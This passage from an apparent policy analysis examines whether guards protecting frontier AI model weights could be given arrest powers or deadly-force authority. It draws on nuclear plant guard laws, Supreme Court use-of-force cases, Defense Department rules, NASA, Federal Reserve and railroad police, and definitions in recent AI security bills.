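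Opponents worried that the law would give a private company's employees the same protection as police officers and endanger people who wandered onto the site by mistake. The antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, in *Nuclear watchdogs object to threat to public safety*, called the bill proof that nuclear power was incompatible with "basic democratic freedoms and civil liberties." The House passed it 102 to 6 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to MichiganVotes' *2014 House Bill 5282 / Public Act 113* (2014).

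A 2013 North Carolina bill would instead have protected guards whose arrests and use of force complied with federal regulations, according to the UNC School of Government's *Nuclear Security Guards/No Liability*. But the federal regulations require plants to teach guards the state's rules on deadly force. A guard trying to find out when shooting was lawful could therefore be sent from state law to the federal regulations and back again.

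### Wyoming's attempt to pass a law

TerraPower asked Wyoming for a guard law because it is building a reactor in Kemmerer, a small town in a county of 4,000 square miles. The sheriff said the company would have more guards than the county had law enforcement officers (Madison 2025, *TerraPower Plant Will Have More Nuclear Cops Than The Local Sheriff's Office*). Darlington estimated that one police officer might take 15 minutes to arrive and a SWAT team 30 minutes to an hour. Some AI data centers are in similarly remote places.

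In Wyoming, Senator Chris Rothfuss objected that the state doesn't usually give civilians a right to use lethal force, particularly when they represent a corporation. He also didn't want guards to have special powers away from the facility. The eventual bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Protection of nuclear facilities* (2026), limited deadly force to the fenced "protected area" and required guards to be certified as peace officers.

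Like Michigan, Wyoming would have allowed deadly force to prevent the theft of special nuclear material, but its bill did not include that crime among the offenses for which guards could detain people. A guard could have shot a thief if necessary to stop the theft, but would have had no express authority to hold the thief for the police unless another listed offense applied.

The bill also left the company partly exposed to liability. At a July 2025 hearing, Senator Tara Nethercott pointed out that an earlier draft protected the guard even though the company would be the one sued, according to Cowboy State Daily's *TerraPower Nuclear Security Force Could Get Legal Protection Under Wyoming Bill* (2025). The 2026 version gave the employer a defense to false arrest claims but still gave only the guard express immunity for a shooting.

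In February 2026 the state Senate rejected the bill 31 to 0. Nethercott said nuclear companies had asked lawmakers to withdraw it because new federal rules would address their concerns (Madison, 2026, *Wyoming Lawmakers Vote Down Nuclear Waste Referendum And Nuclear Cop Bill*). That expectation was optimistic, because the Commission has no clear power to protect guards from state homicide charges.

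### Killing to protect property

The common law, the rules that courts developed case by case, lets people use reasonable force to protect their property but almost never lets them kill for property alone. The Iowa Supreme Court applied this rule in *Katko v. Briney*, the spring-gun case. An owner may push a thief away from a laptop but may not shoot the thief for running off with it, however much the laptop is worth.

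Defending property can still lead to a lawful shooting, but the justification is the danger to people. If an owner blocks the door and the thief pulls a knife, the owner may shoot to stay alive. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of draft laws from 1962, allows deadly force against some thieves and arsonists if they have used or threatened deadly force, or if trying to stop them with less force would put someone in substantial danger of serious injury.

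Legislatures sometimes make exceptions. Arizona lets private prison guards use deadly force to prevent an escape, under Arizona Revised Statutes' *13-416. Justification; use of reasonable and necessary means; definition* (2022). In 2025 Wyoming authorized soldiers, National Guard members and state security officers to use deadly force to defend military equipment, if they follow published military rules. A legislature could make a similar exception for model weights, but the Constitution might limit how guards could use it.

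### The Supreme Court's limits on police

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis police officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old fleeing a burgled house, as he tried to climb a fence. The officer was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed. Garner, who had taken a purse and $10, died. Tennessee law, like the old common law, allowed police to use all necessary force to stop someone fleeing from a felony.

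The Supreme Court held that shooting a suspect is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to them or others. They may infer this threat from a crime in which the suspect seriously hurt someone or threatened to. They must warn the suspect first if feasible.

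Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts generally judge force used during an arrest or other seizure by whether a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight, would have considered it justified. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. Stealing a frontier model would be a serious crime, but that alone would not justify shooting the thief.

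In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a Texas officer stopped a driver over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the car's doorsill as it began to move, and shot him. The lower courts considered only the two seconds before the shooting. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told courts to consider all the circumstances, including earlier events. It did not decide what should happen when officers create the danger themselves. After a shooting at an AI site, a court would therefore consider what alarms the guard had heard, what warnings the intruder had ignored, and whether the guard had rushed into the confrontation.

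These cases concern government officers, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't ordinarily apply to private guards. Robin Fleming, for example, sued the operator of a South Carolina nuclear plant after he flew a glider over it in 2012 and the authorities ordered him to land and took him into custody. A federal appeals court ruled for the operator and found no action "under color of" state law, which his constitutional claim required, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Fourth Circuit Issues Ruling Protecting Actions of Nuclear Plant Operator*.

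The result could change if Congress gave guards arrest powers. In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), the Supreme Court treated an amusement park's guard as acting for the state because he was also a deputy sheriff and used that authority to make an arrest. Courts would probably apply *Garner* to AI guards who used federal arrest powers. Even if Congress described the theft of weights as dangerous, a judge would still decide whether the guard had enough reason to think the particular thief posed a deadly threat.

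### The Defense Department's rule for vital and dangerous property

The Department of Defense's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), also known as Directive 5210.56, allows deadly force to protect some kinds of property. The version revised in 2020 has two categories that might cover model weights:

- Assets vital to national security: property that the President has designated because its theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission and create an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The examples include nuclear weapons and restricted areas containing "sensitive codes."
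- Inherently dangerous property: things that would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury in the wrong hands, such as explosives, portable missiles and biological toxins. The commander at the scene decides what qualifies.

Department personnel may use deadly force to prevent the "actual theft or sabotage" of either. They must give a warning if the situation permits, and they should use less force if it would work without unreasonably increasing the danger to anyone. The directive also allows deadly force to protect critical infrastructure that the President has designated, but only against sabotage or destruction, so a data center in that category would get no special protection against theft.

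The directive applies to armed contractors but doesn't clearly allow them to use deadly force to protect property. It grants that power to "DoD personnel," which it defines as troops and the department's civilian employees. Contractors required to carry guns must also follow state and local law. A guard company working at an AI data center for the military could not safely assume that its employees were allowed to shoot to protect property.

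### Whether model weights fit either category

The President could designate a private company's weights as a vital asset, because the directive covers property that doesn't belong to the Defense Department. But the theft would have to jeopardize a defense mission. Destroying the military's only usable copy of a model might meet that condition. A thief who copied the weights would leave the military's version working, so the danger to the mission would have to come from what an enemy could do with the stolen copy.

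The "sensitive codes" example is the best argument for including weights, because codes are also information that a thief can copy. Weights are worse to lose in one respect, because the military can change a code after it is stolen, but a developer can't change a stolen copy of a model. However, the risk to life may be easier to see with codes that control weapons or reveal military operations.

Weights are harder to describe as inherently dangerous property. A stolen grenade can kill as soon as the thief pulls the pin, but stolen weights do nothing until someone decrypts them if necessary, loads them onto suitable computers, and uses the model to cause harm. The thief may intend that harm or may only want to avoid paying for a competing model.

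Both categories require an imminent threat. The directive defines "imminent" as "a level of certainty that something is ready to happen" and ties it more to circumstances than to a fixed period. A delay of months before the harm is therefore less of an obstacle than uncertainty about whether the harm would happen. The theft of most models would not meet this standard. The theft of a designated model might, if experts had good evidence that the model could help an ordinary person kill many people, and that the thief intended to use it that way or give it to someone who would.

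### An unarmed trespasser at the fence

Suppose a guard sees someone cut through the outer fence at an AI data center at night. The person has no visible weapon and keeps walking after a loudspeaker warning. Under a law like Arizona's, the guard could use physical force and detain the person for trespassing, but could shoot only with a reasonable belief that it was necessary to prevent one of the listed crimes. *Garner* would also forbid shooting merely to stop the person from fleeing. The Defense Department's property rules would not permit shooting either, because no actual theft or sabotage is under way.

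Michigan's supporters argued that someone who looks harmless could have explosives hidden in their clothing. That's true, but a guard would need some evidence of it. A guard at an AI site can also usually wait, because the servers are behind more walls and doors, and the company can lock the doors while guards approach the trespasser.

### An employee leaving with a storage device

The hardest case is an engineer who ignores an order to stop and keeps walking toward the exit with a drive that an alarm suggests may contain the weights. If the drive holds a usable copy, letting it leave could do irreversible harm, even if the engineer is arrested the next morning.

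Even so, existing law would almost never allow the guard to shoot. The engineer is unarmed and hasn't threatened anyone. The alarm might be wrong, and the file might be encrypted or harmless. *Garner* requires probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, and a suspicious drive alone doesn't provide that. If the engineer reached a car, the Defense Department's rules would bar its personnel from shooting at the car solely to disable it, unless the car posed a threat.

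The company has better ways to stop the engineer. It can lock the exit, search bags before people leave, and prevent ordinary employees from copying the weights onto a drive. The guard needs clear authority to hold the engineer and take the drive, which Arizona's law would not provide for theft alone.

### An armed team in the server hall

If several people with rifles break into the server hall and begin removing drives, guards may shoot when they reasonably believe it is necessary to protect themselves or others from death or serious injury. They don't need a special rule about weights to do so. They also don't normally have to let the attackers leave to avoid a fight. In its 1978 explanation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that guards doing their jobs generally had no duty to retreat from a threat to their lives. In Arizona, first-degree burglary and armed robbery could provide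 further grounds for deadly force.

The law is less clear if the attackers run. Under *Garner*, guards acting as police could probably shoot a fleeing person who had just threatened people with a rifle, if they had no other way to prevent the escape and gave a warning when feasible. The Defense Department's rule for fleeing suspects also requires that the escape itself pose an actual or imminent threat of death or serious injury. But if the weights were a designated vital asset, the department's personnel could rely on their separate power to use deadly force to prevent the theft.

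### Arguments for a special rule

The best reason for a special rule is that nobody can undo the theft. Police can recover a stolen painting years later, but a thief can send copies of a model around the world within hours. If that model could help people make a biological weapon or disable hospitals, guards who had to wait until someone's life was in immediate danger would be too late to stop the theft.

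The Energy Department's rule on plutonium already relies on similar reasoning. Congress could treat a few models the same way if expert tests showed they were dangerous enough. Officials would decide in advance which weights qualified, so a guard would not have to judge a model's abilities during a break-in.

### Arguments against it

A shooting is likely to kill or seriously injure someone now, while the theft might never hurt anyone. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a drive holds the weights, a 1 in 10 chance that the thief can read them, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone then uses them to kill 10,000 people. The chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of deaths is 0.1. If the attack would kill a million people, its probability is the same but the expected number of deaths is 10. These figures are invented, but they show how a large enough disaster can seem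 to justify shooting someone even when its probability is far too low to meet the standard of probable cause.

Companies can also reduce the danger without deadly force. They can encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere. During a break-in, they can disconnect the servers from the network and cut their power. These measures could fail, especially against an insider who has the keys, but they make it unsafe to assume that a thief leaving the building has a usable model.

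Guards would also make mistakes. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, authorized couriers would sometimes carry weights out of the building, and if one misunderstood an order to stop, a guard could mistake the courier for a thief.

Guards can already shoot armed attackers when necessary, so a special rule would make the most difference against people who are stealing weights without threatening anyone at the scene. People in this group are also the ones guards would be most likely to shoot by mistake.

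## NASA, the Federal Reserve Banks and the railroads, where guards have police powers outside the nuclear field

A guard facing an engineer walking out with a drive needs the power to arrest more than any special rule on shooting. Congress has given or extended that power to three groups of guards outside the nuclear field. NASA can give it to its contractors' guards. The Federal Reserve Banks, which are neither ordinary federal agencies nor ordinary companies, appoint their own officers. Railroad police work for private companies and get their authority from a state, but federal law lets them use it in other states.

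### NASA's contractor guards

NASA has been able to arm contractors' guards since Congress created the agency in 1958. Section 20133 of the U.S. Code title *National and Commercial Space Programs* lets the NASA Administrator authorize employees of contractors and subcontractors to carry guns while protecting government-owned property at a site the government owns or has under contract.

Congress added arrest powers 30 years later, in what is now section 20134. An armed guard may arrest someone without a warrant for any federal offense committed in the guard's presence, or for a federal felony if the guard has reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it. As with the Energy Department's guards, the Attorney General must approve the regulations.

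NASA's guards can make arrests for any federal crime, while the Energy Department's guards can make them only under laws about atomic energy or government property. NASA's guards must be guarding property that the United States owns, leases or controls, at a facility that NASA owns or has under contract, but the crime doesn't have to involve that property.

This difference could matter in a shared data center. Suppose NASA hired guards to protect its servers in a rented hall, and one of them had good reason to believe that someone was stealing a developer's weights from the next rack. Theft of trade secrets is a federal felony, so the guard could probably arrest the thief, while an Energy Department guard in the same position probably could not. But NASA's law would not help a data center with no NASA property to guard.

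NASA's regulation, *Security Programs; Arrest Authority and Use of Force* (Part 1203b of the Code of Federal Regulations), dates from 1992. Before making arrests, a guard must graduate from NASA's security academy or an equivalent course at another federal agency. A NASA official must then certify the guard in writing, so a contractor can't decide alone which of its guards get police powers. Guards must requalify with their guns twice a year.

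The regulation is broader than the statute in one respect. It lets a guard arrest a person who commits an offense against "a NASA contractor" in the guard's presence. The statute covers only offenses against the United States, and stealing a contractor's laptop may be only a state crime. A guard who relied on the regulation could therefore make an arrest that Congress had not authorized. The Energy Department's outdated list of felonies creates the same risk.

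### When NASA guards may shoot

NASA's guards protect rockets and spacecraft, but Part 1203b lets them use deadly force only when they reasonably believe that a person poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury to them or someone else. They may not use it to save the property, and they may not shoot solely to stop a suspect from escaping or to disable a vehicle.

The Strategic Petroleum Reserve has a similar arrangement, with broad arrest powers and a deadly-force rule limited to protecting life. Congress could do the same for AI guards, who could then arrest a thief carrying weights out of a building but would have no special right to shoot the thief.

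After a guard fires a gun on duty, NASA must promptly suspend the guard with pay or move the guard to work that doesn't involve a firearm. The director of the NASA center where the gun was fired appoints an investigating officer, who reports to that director or to a senior official at headquarters. The same officials then decide what to do, with advice from lawyers. The decision therefore stays within the agency that authorized the guard, which might not satisfy the public if someone had died.

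NASA must also have a management committee that oversees how guards use their arrest powers. But Part 1203b has no complaint procedure for outsiders, and it expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A person a guard arrested improperly would have to rely on the Constitution, the statute or ordinary tort law, and could not win merely by showing that the guard broke NASA's rules.

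### A police force for the Reserve Banks

The 12 Federal Reserve Banks do much of the central bank's daily work, such as distributing cash and processing payments. The Board of Governors, a federal agency, supervises the Reserve Banks, but commercial banks hold their stock. The Reserve Banks are closer to private companies than NASA is, although their stockholders have much less control than those of an ordinary company.

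Until 2001 the Reserve Banks' guards had no common source of authority. Some banks relied on state legislation, some on city governments, and others on security guard laws, according to *The Federal Law Enforcement Training Accreditation Board Grants Reaccreditation* (2014) from FLETA, which accredits federal law enforcement training. An AI company with data centers in several states has a similar problem now.

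Congress gave the Federal Reserve Banks a single federal law for their guards in the Patriot Act, which it passed the month after the September 11 attacks. According to the New York Fed (2025), on the day of the attacks guards at its building, a few blocks from the World Trade Center, pulled dazed people covered in ash inside from the street.

Section 248(q), in the U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers*, lets the Federal Reserve Board authorize "personnel to act as law enforcement officers" and delegate that power to a Reserve Bank. A bank can therefore choose its own police, but they must complete law enforcement training and follow regulations that the Board writes and the Attorney General approves.

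While on duty, these officers may carry guns and make arrests without a warrant for any federal offense committed in their presence. They may also arrest someone for a federal felony they didn't see, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it and the crime took place in the buildings or on the grounds of the Board or a Reserve Bank. The section doesn't require the arrest to happen there too, so an officer could probably arrest someone on the sidewalk outside for a felony theft committed inside.

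Officers can protect a Federal Reserve Bank's "operations" as well as its property and people. This is useful because someone could disrupt electronic payments without taking anything from a vault. In an AI statute, the same word could cover a company's training and running of a model, so the guards' authority would not depend on whether a copied file counted as property on the site.

Section 248(q) doesn't mention deadly force, so the regulations have to cover it. The section also doesn't list the state gun laws it overrides, but it authorizes officers "notwithstanding any other provision of law," which would probably protect an officer carrying a gun that state law bans. A list like the one in section 161A would make the override harder to dispute.

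The Board issued its regulations, with the Attorney General's approval, in June 2002, less than eight months after the Patriot Act. The weapons regulations for nuclear plants also needed the Attorney General's approval but took more than 17 years, so that requirement can't fully explain the delay. The Board had an easier task, because it was writing rules for itself and 12 banks that it already supervised.

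### The officers' work and training

More than 100 officers work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. "This isn't a job where you're busting down doors," said David Gross, who heads the force. The officers guard the bank's headquarters in Manhattan, where the world's largest gold vault lies 80 feet below the street, and a cash-processing center in New Jersey.

Most of a Federal Reserve police officer's work is routine. Officers at the San Francisco bank's offices screen about 550,000 people, 455,000 parcels and 4,200 vehicles a year, according to the SF Fed's *What it Means to be a Federal Reserve Police Officer*. AI guards would probably also spend most of their time on routine screening. They might go years without making an arrest, so they would need regular practice to remember the law.

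The San Francisco bank's new officers take 240 hours of basic training over six weeks, then another 240 hours on the job. They study constitutional law, courtroom testimony, firearms and the use of force. The New York bank's academy lasts 10 weeks and also teaches recruits to calm people down, detect explosives and notice when someone is watching the building. That last skill would be useful at an AI site where spies are a concern.

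Federal Law Enforcement Training Accreditation (FLETA) accredits the Federal Reserve's basic course and reviews it every five years. This gives the banks an outside check on their training, but accreditation can't show whether an officer still remembers what the course taught.

### What auditors found at the Board

The Board's own police force operates under the same regulations as the Reserve Banks' forces. Each force must have an internal oversight committee to inspect it. The Board's Office of Inspector General also oversees the Board's force, and a division of the Board also oversees the Reserve Banks' forces.

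At the Board, the first layer of oversight failed for years. The committee had not inspected the force since 2004 or met since December 2010, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's Law Enforcement Unit Could Benefit From Enhanced Oversight and Controls* (2014). Its members thought they would duplicate the inspector general's work.

The inspector general also found that the force kept poor records. Of 49 badges listed as unassigned, five were not in the safe. Three belonged to serving officers, but nobody could find the other two. The force had no record of what happened to the identification cards of 21 of the 34 officers who left during a three-year period, and it destroyed one card 232 days after its owner left. It had also stopped issuing receipts for guns, although the inspectors accounted for every gun.

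The auditors found no problems with how officers made arrests, carried out searches or used force, but a missing police badge could still help a thief get into a building.

The Board revived the committee, which arranged an inspection in 2015 by three officers from the Reserve Banks. They concluded that the Board's force was complying with all the regulations. But the inspector general could not confirm many of their conclusions, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Guidance and Planning Efforts for Future Evaluations* (2017). One inspector said he had checked 60 training records but had not noted which ones.

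A later audit, the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board’s Law Enforcement Unit Can Clarify Its Authority and Document Processes* (2025), found that building security was generally effective but that the force was making security decisions without formally delegated authority or written standards. In the two buildings where the Board rents space, nobody was responsible for collecting or deactivating the landlord's access cards when employees left. The cards opened the common areas and the elevators to the Board's floors, but not its offices. An AI company that rents part of a data center could easily make the same mistake.

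These audits cover only the Board's force, so they can't show how well the Reserve Banks supervise theirs. Since 2015 the Reserve Banks' committees have had to inspect their forces at least every three years instead of every two, and most have the bank's own audit department do the inspections. This oversight is weaker than the Board's because the external overseer is a division of the Board, not an inspector general. If Congress gave an AI company the same powers, it would need to decide who outside the company could look at the records.

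People can report problems with the Federal Reserve Board's programs to the inspector general's hotline. Federal law protects Board employees who do so from retaliation, but the inspector general's office refers Reserve Bank employees to their own bank's policy.

### Railroad police and the notice to other states

Railroads have employed police since 1855, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Police Officers* (1994), and had about 3,000 officers in 1994. Most held a state commission, which gave them police powers in that state. But an officer who rode with a train into another state might have only a citizen's power of arrest and have to wait for the local police.

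Since 1990, Congress has allowed a railroad police officer commissioned by one state to enforce the laws of any jurisdiction where the railroad owns property. Under section 28101 of the U.S. Code's *Transportation* title, the officer has the same authority as local police there, but only to protect the railroad's employees, passengers, property and cargo, or people and equipment vital to national defense that are moving by rail.

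The federal regulation, Part 207, sets out four steps:

1. The railroad designates someone to become an officer.
2. The state where that person lives or mainly works commissions them.
3. The railroad sends a certified letter to every other state where the officer will work. It includes the officer's name and badge number, the dates of their commission and training, and color photographs of the railroad's badges.
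4. The officer's authority in each of those states begins when the state receives the letter.

The other states don't have to agree, and they can't require a commission of their own. One commenter on the 1994 rule suggested letting those states test officers on local law. The Federal Railroad Administration refused to add any training requirement because it thought one would defeat the purpose of the statute. An officer can therefore arrest people under the laws of a state that has never tested the officer's knowledge of them.

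Unlike guards at NASA and the Reserve Banks, railroad police enforce state law. Under the railroad model, Congress could rely on state crimes such as burglary and trespass, and would not have to widen federal crimes the way the 2002 bill for nuclear plant guards would have.

Section 28101 doesn't mention guns or deadly force either, so an officer's right to carry a weapon and to shoot depends mainly on the law of the state where the officer is working. A similar statute for AI guards would leave the rules on deadly force to laws that already apply to police. It would not give the guards machine guns or a special right to protect weights.

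### How far railroad powers have spread

The Federal Railroad Administration first proposed limiting officers' powers under the rule to railroad property, except when they were chasing someone who had fled from it. Commenters objected that most states already let railroad police investigate crimes elsewhere. The final rule therefore allows investigations and arrests off railroad property if state law permits them.

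AI companies might ask for the same power, but it would be more troubling in their case. A railroad may need to trace stolen cargo across several states, but an AI company's officer might turn up at the home of a former employee who now works for a competitor. The FBI and local police can do that part of the investigation.

Congress widened the law in 2007 to let one railroad borrow another's officers. In 2015 it let railroads use contractors as police, so a security company's employee can become a railroad police officer, but only after a state commissions that person. It also gave officers who move to another state a year to apply for a commission there. These changes appear in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Police Officers* (2016), which took effect without public comment because Congress had left the agency no discretion.

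States decide how much training railroad police need. In Michigan, they must meet the training and employment standards for law enforcement officers, and the state must find each applicant suitable, according to *Licensing Railroad Police Officers* by the Michigan Commission on Law Enforcement Standards (MCOLES). Michigan's railroad officers are thus much more like ordinary police than licensed security guards.

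The federal government does little to supervise railroad police. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2026) estimates that railroads will send 52 notices to states each year, and that the rule's paperwork will take the whole industry about 15 hours a year and cost $1,353. Part 207 doesn't provide for inspections, investigations of shootings or complaints from the public.

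CSX's *Law Enforcement Resources*, which advises local police, describes the appointment and regulation of railroad police as mainly a state responsibility. But state oversight is weaker when officers cross state lines. If an officer commissioned by Indiana wrongly arrested someone in Ohio, Ohio could prosecute the officer but could not revoke the Indiana commission. The person arrested might have to complain to the railroad, to Indiana officials, or to a court.

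Interstate recognition would also help AI companies less than it helps railroads. Most data center guards stay at one site, so they need authority in only one state. A company could use recognition to move officers between sites in different states after a threat, but a state would first have to agree to commission them. Congress would have to create a federal commission for guards at companies in states that refused.

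### Armored-car crews and weapons permits

The Armored Car Industry Reciprocity Act of 1993 (15 U.S.C. 5901 and following) provides a narrower form of interstate recognition. If a crew member has a weapons license from the state where they mainly work, other states must let them carry that weapon while on duty for the armored-car company. That state's licensing must meet minimum federal requirements, including a criminal background check and firearms training. The law doesn't give crews the power to arrest.

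This would suit couriers carrying encrypted weights between data centers. They mainly need to carry their weapons lawfully across state lines, and they can call the police if someone tries to rob them. Under existing law, a company could hire an armored-car firm for some of these trips, but its own guards would not qualify merely because they carried something valuable.

### The objection to company police

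The main objection to company police is that a police officer should serve the public, while a company's officer has to obey an employer with interests of its own. A company in a dispute with its workers or critics can use public power to win, as the railroads and the industries that copied their police did.

In 1865 Pennsylvania gave railroad police statewide authority. The *Railroad Police Fact Sheet* (2025) from the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, describes this as the first of many similar state laws. In 1866 Pennsylvania extended the arrangement to coal and iron companies. For a small fee, these companies could obtain state commissions for men they chose and paid. The Coal and Iron Police protected property, but they also became notorious for breaking strikes and intimidating miners.

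In 1929 several of these officers beat a miner, John Barkoski, to death. The public outcry led Pennsylvania to tighten its rules, and in 1931 Governor Gifford Pinchot ended the coal and iron companies' commissions. The state had to approve each officer, but the companies had still used them against their workers.

Railroads also obtained federal police powers during the Pullman strike of 1894, when workers across much of the country refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. The government deputized about 3,600 men in Chicago as U.S. marshals at the railroads' request, and the railroads selected, armed and paid them. A federal commission that investigated the strike found that the men had acted as railroad employees and federal officers at the same time, without direct control by any government official, and called the arrangement "a bad precedent."

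An AI company would have similar conflicts of interest. Its guards might face protesters, striking workers, or an employee taking documents to a regulator or journalist. Letting them make arrests for trade secret theft would be particularly risky, because the company decides what it treats as secret and an engineer may have a legitimate reason for copying a file. The company could use an arrest to turn a dispute with an employee into a criminal case before anyone outside the company has looked at the evidence.

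### The railroads' reply

Defenders of railroad police argue that today's officers are professionals and that ordinary police can't easily protect a railroad that crosses hundreds of jurisdictions. The Association of American Railroads says the officers are certified law enforcement officers commissioned by states. The Federal Railroad Administration says that before the 1990 law, waiting for someone with the right authority could allow more damage or injuries.

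Groups that might have seen company police as rivals or opponents have also supported the arrangement. The agency received about 40 comments on its 1994 proposal, including some from police departments, the National Sheriffs' Association and railroad unions, and none opposed it. However, the comments concerned interstate powers, not whether companies should have police at all.

Police status can also give people more protection against the guards. Under *Griffin v. Maryland*, if a company guard with police powers mistreats someone during an arrest, that person may be able to bring constitutional claims that they couldn't bring against an ordinary guard. But a lawsuit comes after the arrest and can take years.

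The defenders make a good case that company officers can be competent. They are less convincing about whose interests the officers serve, because good training doesn't stop an employer from giving bad orders. Railroads also need mobile police more than data centers do. An AI company could meet most of its needs with officers who had authority only at its site and had to hand suspects over to the police promptly.

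Apart from any constitutional limits on giving public power to private bodies, Congress could reduce the conflict by barring AI guards from using arrest powers in labor disputes or against employees making lawful disclosures to the government. It could also let an outside official suspend an officer's authority without the company's consent. NASA has a version of this control because it certifies contractors' guards itself. For railroad officers, the state that issued the commission has the power to withdraw it, and that state may be far from where the officer is working.

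## AI security laws and bills and the facilities they would cover

Congress would have to define which property guards at AI companies protect, whereas NASA, the Federal Reserve Banks and the railroads already know what their guards protect. Existing AI laws and bills offer several definitions of a frontier model, but most of them regulate the developer rather than the buildings that hold copies of the weights. The closest thing to a security law for those buildings is section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which orders physical security standards for the Defense Department's AI contractors but gives their guards no powers.

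### Section 1513 and the Defense Department's contractors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires. The things to protect include model weights, source code, training data and the details of a developer's methods. The department must then change its procurement rules to make contractors follow the standards.

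A company falls under the section if it has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host one of these systems. The words "store" and "host" are useful to a drafter because they cover a cloud company that didn't develop the model and a backup site that holds the weights but has no AI chips to run them. The requirements must suit the task, so a company storing an encrypted backup could have lighter duties than one running the model.

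The standards must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. For the most capable systems, they must require protection similar to that given to national security systems, the government's own computers for work such as intelligence and military command. The department could decide that this level of protection requires armed guards and make them a condition of a contract. But a contract can't override a state gun law, widen a guard's power of arrest or protect a guard from a homicide charge.

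Section 1513 gives little detail on physical security. The subjects it lists include insider threats, supply chains, tampering, theft and monitoring, but not fences, guards or alarm response times. The department must build on NIST's cybersecurity publications and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its program for checking contractors' computer security, so the result will probably deal mainly with computers.

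The section also has limits that would matter in a guard law. It doesn't cover a developer's newest model until the department acquires it, even if that is the model a foreign government would most like to steal. Once the department has bought a model, the weights on a commercial server across the country may be identical to the military's copy, but the definition doesn't settle whether they are part of the acquired system.

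A landlord who rents space to a cloud company may have no agreement with the department. The department could make its contractors pass the duties on to subcontractors, but section 1513 doesn't expressly require it to. Section 161k, by comparison, covers the Energy Department's subcontractors at any tier.

### A law without a deadline, and the next defense bill

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. Congress did require a plan with timelines and a status update by June 16, 2026. The update goes to the congressional defense committees, so the department doesn't have to publish it.

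Crowell & Moring compares section 1513 with CMMC, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and became final in the autumn of 2025. A similar delay would put the AI standards in the early 2030s. The firm also expects the requirements to influence companies outside the defense business, because the Defense Department buys so much.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is dated December 8, 2026. Section 234 of that version contains a pilot program on automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such software finds sensitive data and shows who has access to it. It could help the Defense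 Department find copies of model weights it had lost track of, which would help in deciding which buildings need guards.

### Five ways to define what the law covers

The other laws and bills use five main tests:

- Computation: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and several federal proposals cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That number is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
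- Cost: the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.
- Capability: S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. It also covers models that someone could modify to do so.
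- Designation: S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, another U.S. Senate bill, covers models that the Secretary of Defense designates.
- Data center size: the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which the U.S. Congress never passed, covers groups of machines that can perform 10^20 operations per second. It applies a separate 10^26 test to models.

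These laws and bills use the tests to decide who must publish safety plans, submit models for testing, report incidents or be able to shut a model down. A test that works for those duties may work badly for deciding which guards get arms and arrest powers.

### Frontier models below the computation threshold

Computation is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training and count it during training, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the finished model is. But it is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

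Suppose a developer needed 2 × 10^26 operations last year to train a model with a certain level of ability, and its methods are now three times as efficient. It could train an equally able model this year with about 7 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to explain how they secure "nonpublic model weights," but it defines a model weight as a number in a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that had trained one such model would have to explain how it protected that model's weights, but not those of a newer, better model that took less computation. If a guard law borrowed this definition, guards could have special powers at a building that held the older model but not at one that held only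 the newer model.

Obernolte and Trahan later turned one part of their draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, lets a Commerce Department official raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official must consider improvements in efficiency. Raising the threshold would spare developers of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but covering a dangerous model below it would require a lower threshold or a different test.

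The 2024 bill would have had the Commerce Department advise Congress on changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. The AI Kill Switch Act has the Department of Homeland Security update the main definitions itself every year, broadening or narrowing them.

That flexibility would matter because the bill's cost test depends on the price of cloud computing. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Training with 10^26 operations would then cost about $140 million, and the model would be covered. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost about $70 million. The bill doesn't specify whether officials should use the price at the time of training or the current price.

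### Revenue tests and companies with few customers

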